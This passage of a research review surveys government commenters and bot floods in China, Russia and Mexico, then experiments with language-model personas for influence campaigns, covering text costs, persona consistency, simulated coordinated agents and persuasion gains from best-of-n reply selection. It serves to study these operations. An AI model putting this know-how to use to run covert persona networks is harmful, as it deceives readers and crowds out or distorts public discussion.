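- Some of the praise and factual reporting may be argument in disguise, perhaps through sarcasm. The team answers that most posts would be cheerleading even if all of it were. This is true of each main set of posts, though only just for the 498 Weibo accounts (51 percent), and it fails for the pseudonymous accounts among them (46 percent).

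The first reading has the most independent support. Han (2015), in *Manufacturing Consent in Cyberspace*, drew on leaked documents, interviews and years of watching Chinese forums, and concluded that many commenters write mainly for their superiors. For a 2008 campaign called "Liberate Thinking and Develop Hengyang", the city of Hengyang's propaganda office ordered commenters to post 1,000 replies in a single forum thread and gave each county and bureau a quota. A second notice, headed "Urgent Task", required at least 60 contributions from every commenter within a week. The thread ended with 1,115 replies, but the public hardly took part. No replies arrived between 3 and 10 November, then 23 appeared in under an hour.

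Hengyang's thread had the same sudden bursts as Zhanggong's posts, but there was no unrest to distract people from. As in Hengyang, commenters in Zhanggong sent in their posts to claim credit. If their superiors cared mainly about the number of posts, slogans about martyrs made sense, since they were quick to write and couldn't get anyone into trouble. That would also explain why so many posts went to government websites. It explains the posts from the evening of the Shanshan riots less well, and an office could have used routine methods on ordinary days and distraction in emergencies.

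Han's evidence also seems to conflict with the team's reply about surveillance. Han found that users often recognised official commenters by their stiff language, new accounts and repetition, while King and colleagues found users accusing the wrong people. Both findings could be true if readers notice clumsy official posts under news reports but, during an argument, suspect whoever disagrees with them.

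### Commenters who stayed on the subject

Other Chinese commenters did discuss the matter at hand. A recruitment notice from Zhengding county, which Han quotes, asked them to both rebut and distract. They were to answer questions about controversial incidents, explain government policy and stop rumours, and also to "divert netizens' emotions".

Han also describes the 2013 trial of Bo Xilai, a senior politician with many supporters, which took place during the period the Zhanggong emails cover. One report about the trial on the news site NetEase drew 396 comments. Almost all praised the government or the fairness of the trial, and none directly questioned it, although NetEase's readers were known for being critical. Two users from opposite ends of the country posted an identical sentence. This was flooding, but the comments were about the trial, so a search for changes of subject would have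 missed it.

It is unclear how King and colleagues' scheme would classify such comments. They could count as argument because they take a position on a controversial event, or as simple praise because they do not reply to anyone. The example is also weaker evidence than the Zhanggong posts, because Han identified the commenters from their language and behaviour rather than from a list of known accounts. In addition, censors were deleting negative comments at the time, which would have made the remaining ones look more uniform.

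King and colleagues found anecdotal evidence that the police and the Communist Youth League also fabricated posts, and they could not rule out that these organisations wrote other kinds of content. OpenAI later described a police operation that used abuse and false complaints, which suggests that this caution was justified. China Research Center's *Contesting Cyberspace in China*, which describes a later book by Han, also mentions state-sponsored and volunteer commenters who denigrate dissidents.

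### Responses and later evidence

The closest the Chinese government came to replying was a 2016 editorial, published only in Chinese, in *Global Times*, a newspaper that belongs to the Communist Party's *People's Daily*. It appeared after a reporter obtained a draft of the study and some 5,000 news outlets covered it within days. The editorial defended "public opinion guidance" as necessary and summarised the findings without disputing them, except to imply that the researchers had confused official commenters with unofficial ones.

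King and colleagues treat the editorial as tacit confirmation of the leak and of their results. That seems too generous, because the newspaper is close to the government but is not the government itself, and leaving a statistic unchallenged doesn't mean its editors checked it. The editorial is better evidence that officials were willing to defend the practice in public. It also claimed that Chinese society broadly agreed with them. To test this, the team examined comments that expressed a view and found 82 percent support on the newspaper's own site but only 30 percent on Weibo, where 63 percent were critical. King had given a higher figure for the opposition, 80 percent, in an interview for Harvard Magazine's *Fake social media posts aim to distract*.

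A second leak offers some evidence that government commenters used distraction in a later crisis. ProPublica's *Leaked Documents Show How China's Army of Paid Internet Trolls Helped Censor the Coronavirus*, a joint investigation with *The New York Times*, drew on more than 3,200 directives and 1,800 other files from the internet regulator's offices in Hangzhou. In February 2020 Li Wenliang, a doctor whom police had threatened for warning colleagues about the new virus, died of COVID-19, and grief and anger spread across Chinese social media. According to the investigation, officials then had commenters flood the platforms with "distracting chatter".

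That phrase is the journalists' own. In the order they quote, officials tell commenters to guide public opinion, hide their identity and "avoid crude patriotism and sarcastic praise". If commenters obeyed, their posts would have been rather different from Zhanggong's "I love China". One Hangzhou district also boasted that its comments had calmed residents' panic, which sounds more like reassurance about the virus than a change of subject. The files are strong evidence of what officials ordered, but unlike King and colleagues, the journalists did not classify a large sample of the resulting posts. After the protests against COVID controls in late 2022, China Digital Times, a website that tracks Chinese censorship, again reported attempts at distraction in the official response.

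The Hangzhou investigation also found commenters who were paid per task. In Guangzhou, an original post of more than 400 characters earned 25 dollars and a repost earned one cent. Han had found payments of 10 to 50 Chinese cents a post in other places. The popular story that commenters are paid per post, which King and colleagues call incorrect, therefore appears to be wrong about Zhanggong but right about some other places.

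Miller (2016), in *Automated detection of Chinese Government astroturfers using network and social metadata*, looked for government commenters using information about accounts and their behaviour, without reading the comments. ("Astroturfing" means faking grassroots support.) Miller analysed 70 million comments on 19 Chinese news sites and estimated that government commenters wrote about 15 percent of them. This is far above any of the ratios for commercial social media, so a reader's chance of seeing an official comment apparently depended a great deal on the site. Miller's models identified posts from a leaked set of government comments with up to 94.1 percent accuracy. These results support using behaviour to find commenters, but they do not show whether the comments argued or distracted.

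Gallagher and Miller (2021), in *Who not what*, question King and colleagues' view that the authorities decide what to suppress based on its content. They studied which users social media companies reported to the government and found that the choice often depended more on who was posting than on what they wrote. Officials might distract from a protest for the reasons King and colleagues give but use other rules to decide whom to punish.

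The Zhanggong study did not establish whether the posts worked. Wong and Liang (2021), in *Attraction or Distraction*, later tested a related tactic. They showed Chinese internet users real Weibo posts about somewhat controversial policies and let them choose between "recommended" comments, which supported the policy, and other users' comments, which criticised it. People tended to choose the critical ones. Those who could read comments also supported the policies less than those who could not. But the supportive comments were about the policy, so the experiment did not test distraction. If praising a policy does little to raise support for it, officials might reasonably prefer to change the subject.

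The Zhanggong emails are at least twelve years old, and China has since changed how it organises online commenters. *A Different Kind of Army*, an analysis by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a recruitment drive that began in 2015, when the education ministry and the Communist Youth League told universities to supply teams of volunteers. The number of commenters in Zhejiang province rose from 800 in 2012 to more than 500,000 in 2016. CSET estimates that the Party can call on over 20 million volunteers nationally, in addition to 2 million paid commenters. A Youth League plan from Shandong province told volunteers to "resolutely resist, actively refute, and actively report" statements that the Party considered wrong. Volunteers following such plans would argue with critics, which Zhanggong's civil servants avoided, but the plans are not evidence of what the volunteers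 actually wrote.

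## Platform data: floods of posts in Russia and elsewhere, and their effects

The Zhanggong emails record what commenters in one Chinese district wrote, but not how many people read it or what those readers did next. Platform data can provide some of this information and show whether fake accounts in other countries avoid argument. In Russia and Mexico, fake accounts flooded protest hashtags with spam that argued with nobody, though some also jeered at opponents or threatened them. Researchers have counted enormous numbers of such posts and occasionally measured who saw them, but very few have tested whether people stopped talking as a result.

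### What Russian bots did when the opposition was active

Stukal and colleagues studied when pro-government bots on Russian Twitter became more active and what they posted at those times. They collected about 32 million tweets about Russian politics from 2015 to 2018, posted by about 1.4 million accounts.

To find the bots, trained coders first labelled a sample of accounts as bots or humans. The team drew ten random subsets of these accounts and trained four different programs on each. It treated an account as a bot only if, for most of the subsets, all four programs classified it as one. This strict rule keeps most human users out of the results, but it misses any bot that could have fooled the coders. Another program classified the bots by their politics and labelled about half of them neutral. For the main analysis, the team kept 1,516 bots that it was confident were pro-government.

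It then compared ordinary days with days when the opposition was busy, either on the streets or online. Only protests of at least 1,000 people counted. For online activity, the team followed 15 accounts belonging to activists, independent journalists and sympathetic media, and identified the 24 days when they posted at least five times their usual number of tweets. Only two of those days coincided with a street protest, so the team could estimate the effects of protests and online activity separately.

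| Tactic | What the team counted | Change when the opposition was busy online | Change during street protests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Tweets per bot | About one more | About a quarter of a tweet more |
| Range of sources | Different accounts that each bot retweeted | More | More, but about half the online effect |
| Praise for Putin | Tweets mentioning Vladimir Putin | About half a tweet more | Fewer |
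| Attacks on opponents | Tweets mentioning the opposition leader Alexei Navalny | Barely different from randomly chosen days | Very slightly more |

The bots reacted more strongly to online activity than to protests, except in their attacks on Navalny. The paper puts the difference in volume at 2.7 to 1, although its rounded figures suggest about 4 to 1. Each bot's activity changed little, but on a busy day online the bots together posted about 1,500 extra tweets, roughly 750 of which mentioned Putin. The team considers this a minimum because its members have elsewhere estimated that Russian Twitter had around 30,000 pro-government bots.

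Stukal and colleagues conclude that the bots served mainly to control online discussion, and less to prevent street protests. The Chinese authorities, according to King and colleagues, have a different priority: they tolerate complaints but worry about gatherings. But the people running the Russian bots may not have been officials. Stukal and colleagues suggest that politicians and businesspeople could use bots to show loyalty to the Kremlin, and they would have a good chance of being noticed on days when the opposition dominates Twitter. If so, the timing of the bot activity may reflect what its sponsors thought would impress the Kremlin more than what the government feared.

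It is also hard to tell whether the bots were changing the subject. The team gathered tweets by searching for words connected with Russian politics, so it would have missed most bots that responded to a protest by posting about non-political subjects. It measured distraction by the range of accounts a bot retweeted, reasoning that a wide mix of news makes it harder to concentrate on a protest. But a bot can retweet many different accounts that are all discussing the same protest. Bots that mostly repost headlines would also have had more to repost on days with more political news, whether or not anyone had instructed them to respond.

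The team did not test for rebuttal either. It counted any tweet that mentioned Putin as praise, so a reply to his critics would usually have counted as praise too. The clearest similarity to Zhanggong is that the bots barely increased their attacks on the opposition's best-known leader when the opposition was active. Joshua Tucker, one of the paper's authors, said in *Researchers Detail Use of Bots to Quash Russian Opposition, Cheerlead for Putin* (Hendrix, 2022) that China had pioneered ways to restrict content, while Russia was innovative in trying to change the conversation. The Zhanggong emails suggest that China was also trying to change the conversation.

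All these results concern how much the bots posted. The study did not measure how many people saw the tweets, or whether anyone left a discussion or stayed away from a protest.

### Evasion in Venezuela, attacks in Russia and Mexico

Venezuela's government also tended to avoid the subjects its critics raised. Munger, Bonneau and colleagues (2018), in *Elites Tweet to Get Feet Off the Streets*, analysed tweets by Venezuelan legislators during the 2014 protests against President Nicolás Maduro. They used a topic model, a program that groups texts by the words they share, and compared the hashtags each side used. They found that the government's side put forward several competing stories about matters unrelated to the opposition's criticism. These legislators posted under their own names, so politicians evidently use distraction even when they have no fake identity to protect.

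Some Russian operators preferred to attack. According to Global Voices (2015), an international news site, Russian trolls (people paid to post while posing as ordinary users) flooded comment sections with scripted complaints about the West or the liberal opposition. State media then reported these comments as "bloggers' outrage", which started more conversations online. Posts about cherry trees would not have worked here, because the operators needed comments that journalists could quote. Motherboard's *Mexico's Troll Bots Are Threatening the Lives of Activists* reported that fake accounts in Mexico went further and threatened activists. Neither report measured what share of posts were attacks, so their findings cannot be compared with the percentages from Zhanggong.

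In *Five Incidents, One Theme*, Verkamp and Gupta looked for a common pattern in five political hashtags that spammers had flooded in 2011 and 2012, two about China and one each about Syria, Russia and Mexico. The spam varied so much between incidents that the researchers found it hard to generalise. In all five, however, the spammers had registered their accounts in blocks and given them automatically generated usernames.

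### A third of the tweets: Russia, December 2011

The best documented of these hashtag floods followed Russia's disputed parliamentary election in December 2011. ABC News' *How to Stop a Twitter Revolution* (2011) described a young Muscovite searching for #Triumfalnaya, named after the square where protesters were gathering, to find out when to go and what the police were doing. The search returned hundreds of messages that were either unrelated to the protest or angrily pro-government.

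Thomas, Grier and Paxson (2012), in *Adapting Social Spam Infrastructure for Political Censorship*, reconstructed the flood from Twitter's registration, login and search records. They started with the Russian version of #Triumfalnaya and added other hashtags the same accounts had used, for a total of 20. On 5 and 6 December, 46,846 accounts posted under these hashtags. Twitter's spam filter had since suspended 24,203 of them, and the team identified another 1,657 as bots, largely because their names and email addresses followed the same patterns.

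These 25,860 bots made up more than half of the accounts. Over two days they posted 440,793 tweets, a third of the total, while everyone else posted 876,774. The bots' tweets came mostly in two waves, on the first evening and the second afternoon, peaking at 1,846 a minute. Someone searching at those times would have found a larger share of spam.

On the second day, the bots posted a steady stream of incomprehensible tweets, mixed with partisan jeers. This flooding got in readers' way but did little to distract them, since gibberish gave them no other subject to discuss.

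The operator had probably bought the accounts from a company that registers them in bulk for spammers. Almost all the accounts used addresses from the Russian email provider mail.ru. When Thomas and colleagues searched Twitter for other accounts with the same naming patterns, they found about 975,000, most of them dormant. Only 1 percent of the bots' logins came from Russia, compared with 56 percent of genuine users' logins. The team could not find out who had ordered the flood.

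Earlier, in May 2011, 4,215 of these bots had posted tweets mocking a prominent anti-corruption blogger. The tweets had no audience because the bots had no real followers and did not use hashtags. The same accounts became a nuisance in December because they posted where people were already reading.

Even then, Twitter's search engine hid some of the flood. Users could sort results by newest first or by "relevance", the default, which favoured popular tweets and those from accounts close to the user's own network. People ran 1.1 million relevance searches on the affected hashtags, compared with 233,000 searches for the newest tweets. The relevance results contained 53 percent fewer tweets from bots on average, and 64 percent fewer among the five most recent tweets at the top of the page.

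The paper does not give the share of spam in each kind of search. If bots' tweets made up the same share of newest-first results as of the hashtags themselves, a typical page of 15 results would have had five of them, and a page ranked by relevance two or three. Twitter's ranking would then have given a bot's tweet a little over a third of the weight of a genuine one. The worked example about #KeepStAnnes assumed one-twentieth, so ranking may reduce a real flood less than the example implied.

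The study therefore comes close to measuring the first of the three outcomes, how many people saw the discussion. It records what Twitter showed to people who searched, but not how far down the page they read. It cannot show whether genuine users gave up on the hashtags or whether fewer people went to the square. The flood did not end the protests, which faded only after the 2012 presidential election (Spaiser, Chadefaux and colleagues, 2017, *Communication power struggles on social media*), but nobody knows how large they would have been without the flood.

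### Who saw deceptive networks in the 2020 US election

The most complete record of who saw fake accounts' posts comes from Facebook and Instagram. In *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections*, Appel, Kim and colleagues (2026) worked with Meta, which owns both platforms, to study 49 networks that Meta had removed for misleading people about who was behind them. Meta had classed 13 as attempts to manipulate public debate and 36 as businesses that used political material to make money, usually by drawing people to websites with advertisements.

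Between June 2020 and February 2021, at least 37 million American adults on Facebook saw something from these networks, as did 3 million on Instagram. That was about 15 percent of Facebook's active adult users in the country and 2 percent of Instagram's. Facebook counted a post as viewed if it was on screen for more than a quarter of a second.

Three networks accounted for more than 70 percent of the people reached. The largest was Rally Forge, an American marketing firm that ran fake profiles on behalf of Turning Point USA, a non-profit organisation. It reached 13.4 million Facebook users. A group in Kosovo, which posted memes and links to copied Fox News articles, reached about 10.5 million, and another money-making network reached about 9.7 million. Eight networks reached fewer than 1,000 Facebook users each.

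The successful networks depended on ordinary users to reshare their posts. Rally Forge's own accounts reached only 1.3 million people, but reshares by people outside the network reached 13 million. Fewer than 6 percent of the Facebook users who saw material from any of the networks reshared it. An operator who relies on reshares needs posts that people like or agree with, whereas the Russian bots of 2011 could disrupt discussion with gibberish.

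A network can also reach millions of people without crowding out what else they read. Appel and colleagues had detailed records for users who had agreed to take part in research. Among those who saw anything from the networks in the 41 days before the election, the networks' posts made up an average of 0.3 percent of the political posts they saw on Facebook. Even for the most exposed 1 percent, the share was only around 3 percent. That is too few to hide a protest from users. The flood in Russia could fill a third of the conversation because it concentrated on 20 hashtags for two days.

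The American figures leave out comments, which Rally Forge used heavily. An operator who wanted to interrupt a discussion would probably do it in the comments, so the study may have missed the activity most relevant to suppression. The researchers also had to rely on Meta to identify the accounts in a network, and could not check whether it had found them all.

Some participants had their feeds changed for a related set of experiments. Those who saw the newest posts first saw less from the deceptive networks than those with Facebook's usual ranking. It can still be true that floods do best on pages that show the newest posts first, because anyone can post under a hashtag, while a Facebook feed consists mainly of posts from friends, groups and pages the user has chosen. The result is tentative because people with the changed feed also used Facebook less, and too few of them saw the networks'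 posts for the researchers to separate the effect of the feed order from that of spending less time on Facebook.

Appel and colleagues looked for effects on people who saw posts from two of the money-making networks, the one in Kosovo and another in North Macedonia. These people were worse than other participants at telling true from false information, and clicked on more partisan news. Most of the difference disappeared once the team adjusted for existing characteristics, such as people's politics and trust in the media. The researchers warn against treating this as evidence either that the networks had an effect or that they had none. The study measures exposure to the posts better than any other described here, but it did not examine whether people posted less or stayed at home.

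### Did Russian trolls change the subject?

Stronger evidence of an effect on discussion comes from LiveJournal, a blogging site that was popular with Russian dissidents. In March 2015 the independent newspaper *Novaya Gazeta* published a leaked list of about 700 accounts that paid trolls had allegedly used there. Sobolev (2019), in *Dictators in the Spotlight*, collected the discussions in which these accounts had commented. Ordinary users had started about 20,000 of these discussions with posts on sensitive subjects, some 12,000 on Russia's conflicts with Ukraine and the West and 8,000 on its economic crisis.

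Sobolev's method was to compare what other people wrote just before and just after a troll arrived.

1. He found the first comment by a troll in each discussion.
2. He removed all the trolls' comments, so that only other people's remained.
3. He grouped these into half-hour blocks, covering five hours on either side of the first troll's arrival.
4. He used a topic model to estimate how much of each block was about the anti-government topic that had dominated before the troll appeared.
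5. He looked for a sudden change at the moment of arrival, after allowing for the direction in which the discussion was already moving.

In political discussions, the share of the anti-government topic fell by 15 percentage points. It had been rising before the troll arrived, and afterwards it stayed flat. Pro-government topics gained only about one point, so most of the attention moved to other topics. In discussions of the economy, the trolls had no detectable effect. Sobolev concludes that it is harder to distract people from economic grievances than from ideological opposition. That seems plausible, since people notice higher food prices without reading about them on a blog.

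The method assumes that, within a short period, the exact moment when a troll arrives is random. Sobolev argues that this is reasonable because the trolls worked fixed shifts and had to comment on many posts a day. He also tested whether any newcomer would have had the same effect by treating randomly chosen ordinary users as if they were trolls, and found that their arrival had no effect on average.

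The leaked list may also have omitted some trolls, whose comments would then have been counted as ordinary users' comments. Sobolev trained a program to recognise the listed trolls by their blog posts and applied it to 650 other participants. Fewer than 3 percent looked more like trolls than like ordinary users.

A more basic worry is that Sobolev tracked whichever topic had dominated before the troll arrived. If a researcher picks a topic because it has just been prominent, its share is likely to fall afterwards even if no troll appears. But the same fall should then have occurred in discussions of the economy, and it did not. The effect on political discussions is probably real, although its exact size depends on how well the topic model separated one subject from another. The model identified the anti-government topic by words such as "war", "Ukraine" and "Donbas". If users stopped discussing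 the war to accuse the newcomer of being paid, the method would count that as a successful diversion, since the troll would still have drawn them away from the topic.

How the trolls caused the change is less clear, because Sobolev did not sort their comments into rebuttal and distraction. One of his examples seems to combine the two. In August 2014 Andrei Kuraev, an Orthodox cleric, complained that Russia's ban on European food would deprive churchgoers of olives during Lent. Readers discussed the ban until a troll commented that the problem would disappear in a couple of years, because Crimea, which Russia had recently annexed, was a perfect place to grow olives. The comment answers Kuraev's complaint, but it also invites people to talk about growing olives instead of the government's decision. Sobolev describes a similar tactic, where trolls responded to criticism of Russia by asking about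 the behaviour of the United States.

These examples complicate the theory that argument keeps a discussion on its subject. A reply can get people talking about the least dangerous part of a complaint. An operator who wants to divert a discussion may therefore do better with a slightly provocative answer than with a picture of cherry trees, which people can easily ignore. Sobolev did not compare the two kinds of comment, so his data cannot show which works better.

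Most of what the trolls published on their own blogs had nothing to do with politics. Sobolev suggests that they were building reputations as ordinary users so that people would take them seriously when they joined a political discussion. A persona's post about cherry trees may therefore be meant to make it look like an ordinary user rather than to distract anyone.

Sobolev's study is more relevant to participation than to the other two outcomes, but it measures what participants wrote about rather than the number of participants. A discussion could shift from the war to olives, for example, while everyone kept posting. The study also doesn't cover the many people who read the comments without posting, or anything that happened offline.

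### Mexico's numbered hashtags

The hashtag #YaMeCanse is a test case for whether a flood drives people away. In November 2014, Mexico's attorney general said "Ya me cansé" ("I'm tired") near the end of a press conference about 43 trainee teachers who had disappeared. Protesters turned the phrase into Mexico's most used protest hashtag until then, with more than 2 million tweets in a month. Accounts that did little except repeat the hashtag then began to flood it. Genuine users moved to #YaMeCanse2, then to #YaMeCanse3 when the spam followed them, and eventually reached #YaMeCanse25.

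Suárez-Serrato, Roberts and colleagues (2016), in *On the influence of social bots in online protests*, wanted to know whether more bot activity made people lose track of the conversation. They had 152,757 tweets that activists had saved at the time from the first five hashtags. They ran the 28,159 accounts involved through BotOrNot, a program that estimates how likely an account is to be a bot. Judging by the timing of their posts, 4 to 5 percent of the accounts under each hashtag were probably bots. Another 10 to 14 percent no longer existed, and the team thought many of those had been bots too.

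The paper's summary says the bots played a critical role in disrupting the protesters' communication, but the analysis, which the team calls preliminary, shows only that bots were present. The number of accounts in the data falls 97 percent, from 14,756 for the first hashtag to 437 for the fifth. This isn't a reliable measure of how many supporters the protest lost, because the activists saved tweets from each hashtag only for limited periods, and the counts partly reflect when they were collecting. The study didn't measure any of the three outcomes.

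Journalists offered some evidence that the flood made the protest less visible. Remezcla's *Was the #YaMeCansé Hashtag Hijacked By EPN Twitter Bots?* reported that the hashtag had suddenly disappeared from Mexico's list of trending topics while people were still using it heavily. Motherboard's *The Protest Mexico's Pro-Government Twitter Bots Couldn't Silence* explained that spam can trick Twitter's algorithm into removing a hashtag from the list. If that happened here, the extra posts got the hashtag removed, whereas an operator might fear that they would push it up the list. But the list favoured subjects that people were discussing more than before, so a hashtag several weeks old might have dropped off even without the spam. Motherboard also suggested that the flood did comparatively little damage to the connections between genuine users.

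A flood may do more harm when people need information quickly. Vice's *How Mexican Twitter Bots Shut Down Dissent* describes a protest in Mexico City that December at which someone tweeted a map of an area full of police so that people could leave safely. The tweet used #RompeElMiedo ("Break the fear"), a hashtag under which journalists and activists documented abuses. Within 20 to 30 minutes, bots had filled the hashtag with spam. Protesters who searched for the map after that would have had trouble finding it, though nobody counted how many did.

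However, bots are not always used to suppress a political hashtag. In *Socialbots supporting human rights*, Velázquez, Yazdani and Suárez-Serrato (2018) studied Mexican tweets about a report on human rights abuses in Tanhuato and found that bots had helped the information spread among human users. The number of bots under a hashtag is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone is trying to silence the people who use it, or succeeding.

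The numbered hashtags could still provide a better test. With all the tweets, researchers could follow genuine users from one hashtag to the next and check whether more of them dropped out after heavier spam. Suárez-Serrato and colleagues planned to gather a more representative sample and look for a causal link between the volume of bot tweets and the moves from one hashtag to another.

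## Experiments: what language-model personas can do, and at what cost

Most floods and troll campaigns that researchers have measured on real platforms took place before operators had capable language models. Experiments suggest that a model can write an operator's posts for almost nothing, keep a persona in character and argue well enough to change some people's minds. It is much less clear whether a model can stop people talking, because few experiments have tested this.

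### What the text costs, and what it leaves out

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and companies usually charge by the token. King and colleagues attributed 448 million posts a year to the Chinese government. Generating that many posts at 100 tokens each, or about 75 English words, would take 44.8 billion tokens and cost $22,400 at an illustrative price of $0.50 per million tokens. People writing the same number of posts at two minutes each would need about 15 million hours, or a year's work for some 7,500 full-time staff.

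That is a small workforce for a country that CSET estimates has 2 million paid commenters. Writing slogans was probably never much of an obstacle for the Chinese state. It was more of an obstacle for a small party, a company or a single annoyed official, so they gain more from cheap text. The 3,500 posts about cherry trees under #KeepStAnnes would cost less than 20 cents in tokens, and the 70,000 that the operator needed on a platform that ranks by engagement would cost $3.50.

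Answering a critic well costs more than posting a slogan, because the model has to read what the critic wrote. If it reads 1,000 tokens of discussion before each reply, and reading costs the same as writing, 448 million replies would cost about $246,000. A person might need 15 minutes for each reply, so 448 million would occupy 56,000 full-time staff. Using a model therefore saves far more labour when answering critics than when posting slogans.

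However, the operator also needs accounts to post from. A platform may demand a phone number for each account and block groups of accounts that share an internet connection, so the operator has to buy numbers and disguise where the traffic comes from. King and colleagues' figures for Zhanggong imply about 150 posts a year per pseudonymous account. At that rate, 448 million posts a year would take about 3 million accounts. At an illustrative price of one dollar each, the accounts would cost more than a hundred times as much as the text.

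The cost of a campaign also depends on how long its accounts survive. The bots that flooded Russian hashtags in December 2011 posted an average of 17 tweets each over two days. If a platform removed every account after 17 posts, the operator would need 26 million accounts instead of 3 million. Cheap text does little to reduce this expense, but an operator who wants to argue with a few dozen critics can manage with a few dozen accounts. A government could avoid some of the expense at home by telling its employees to post under their own names, or by telling a platform to leave the government's personas alone. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* points out that experiments that produce political text cheaply do not establish the cost of a complete campaign.

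### Keeping a persona in character

An account meant to last for months needs a believable character. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, tested whether small models could maintain one. The four models were Qwen3-30B, Gemma 3 27B, Mistral Small 3.2 and Gemini Nano, which runs inside Google's Chrome browser. All four run on hardware that an individual can buy, so an operator can use them without depending on an AI company, which might notice the campaign and cut off access.

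Olejnik wrote eight personas, each with a political position, a communication style, a tone and an instruction, such as to disagree or be curious. One was far right, empathetic and analytical, and another was moderate, formal and condescending. The discussions came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite counterarguments and mark the reply that changed their mind. For each of 180 discussions, every persona replied once to the original post and once to the human comment that had changed the poster's mind. Repeating this with four models produced 11,520 replies.

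Persona fidelity is the study's measure of how well a reply fits its persona. A language model scored each reply from 1 to 5 on each of communication style, tone and political stance, and fidelity is the average of the three scores. The models' median scores were between 4.1 and 4.3, and scores depended more on the persona than on the model. None of the models refused any requests.

The judge was Qwen3-30B, one of the four models tested. It doesn't seem to have been biased towards its own replies, since they received the lowest scores, but no human checked its scoring. A high score means that one language model recognised the persona another was imitating, which is easier than convincing a forum's regular users that the persona is a real person.

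The far-left and far-right personas became more extreme when they argued. The judge rated 42 to 64 percent of their replies to the original posts as extreme, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 85 percent of their replies to the winning comments. An operator who tells such personas to answer critics may therefore get more extreme and conspicuous posts than intended.

Olejnik argues that consistency lets a persona join many conversations without contradicting itself, but may also expose it as software if its opinions and rhetoric hardly vary, whatever the subject and whoever it is talking to. This is plausible, but the study scored only the models' replies. Without scores for human commenters, it cannot show that the personas were more consistent than real people with strong political views, who can also be very predictable. The replies were also separate pieces of about 300 characters,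 so no persona had to stay consistent with what it had written a month earlier.

Every task in the experiment was a debate. The study is therefore evidence that cheap models can produce rebuttals, but it did not test whether the personas could distract people from a subject.

### Simulated campaigns

Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, simulated a whole campaign on a small imitation of Twitter with 50 language-model agents. Ten were instructed to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users with profiles taken from real Twitter accounts. Half of these users leaned towards the campaign's side and half against it.

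The team varied what the campaign's agents knew. Some groups knew only their goal, while others also knew who their teammates were. Agents in a third set of groups met every five rounds to review their results and propose tactics, which a separate agent turned into a shared strategy. The team ran each version three times.

| Average result | Goal only | Teammates known | Regular meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
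| Share of the campaign agents' reshares that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Overlap in what pairs of campaign agents reshared (0 to 1) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Similarity of the campaign agents' posts (maximum 1) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Reshares by ordinary users per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by ordinary users per campaign post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

Agents that only knew who their teammates were achieved most of the coordination seen among agents that held meetings. They copied messages that had done well and boosted one another's posts without being given tactics. An operator may therefore not need to direct every account. But the agents' posts were far more alike than those of the ordinary users, whose similarity was about 0.62. Agents that organise themselves may still leave the patterns used to detect coordination, at least if the operator hasn't told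 them to avoid doing so.

In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran much larger campaigns, with 10,000 simulated civilians and 1,000 campaign agents privately guided by a manager. One campaign promoted trust in Russia and support for eating insects, and another tried to reduce trust in public institutions. They ran each campaign 13 times and compared each run with a matching one without campaign agents. On a scale from 0 to 10, the first campaign moved average opinion by about 0.13 points on each of its subjects, and the second moved it by 0.34.

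The researchers chose the rule that produced these opinion shifts. When a simulated civilian saw a relevant post, a language model rated how persuasive the post was. The program multiplied that rating by the civilian's trust in the source, a weight for repeated exposure and several other factors, then changed the civilian's opinion by the result. The study is useful for tracing how a campaign's messages spread, but the researchers warn that its results do not estimate real-world persuasion.

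The same rule makes the simulation a poor test of distraction. A post about cherry trees isn't relevant to trust in public institutions, so reading it wouldn't change any simulated opinions. It could have an effect only by crowding out other posts. A test of distraction would need a measure such as how many of the civilians' own posts concerned the campaign's subject. Olejnik and colleagues recorded this only in the runs with a campaign, so there is no baseline to compare it with.

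Simulated users also cannot show whether real people would fall silent. A language model playing a hospital supporter doesn't get bored or fear the police, and it has no neighbour to go to the town hall with. It may also follow a campaign too readily. In Orlando and colleagues' simulation, over 80 percent of the ordinary users who leaned towards the campaign's side had adopted its hashtag by the time they had seen ten campaign posts, a rate that real hashtags rarely reach even among sympathisers.

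### How well language models argue

Experiments with real people leave little doubt that language models can persuade. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 adults in the UK. In conversations that lasted nine minutes on average, the models tried to persuade each participant of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the team compared them with people who had not had a persuasive conversation.

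Talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people about 9 points towards its position, compared with 6.1 points for reading a 200-word message it wrote. Between 36 and 42 percent of the conversation's effect remained a month later. The written message is probably the better guide to the effect of an ordinary post, though few people read a stranger's post as carefully as a paid participant reads a survey.

Facts, or claims that looked like facts, helped most. Instructing the models to use information and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, while giving them personal details about their partners added less than half a point. Model size mattered less than later training. The trend across models suggested that using ten times as much computing power in the initial training would add about 1.6 points, but two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5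 points apart.

Such methods can also help a cheap model. Hackenburg and colleagues had a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, write at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An operator who copied the method would pay to generate at least a dozen replies for each one posted, which is affordable at current prices for text generation.

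Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the best combination of methods had an average effect of 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. In those conversations, the models made 22.5 checkable claims on average, and 30 percent of them were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent across all conditions. A persona network that argued this way would make many inaccurate claims that fact-checkers could find.

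Opinions about well-known candidates may be harder to change. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment with more than 2,000 people, published in *Nature*. About six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

### The undisclosed personas on Reddit

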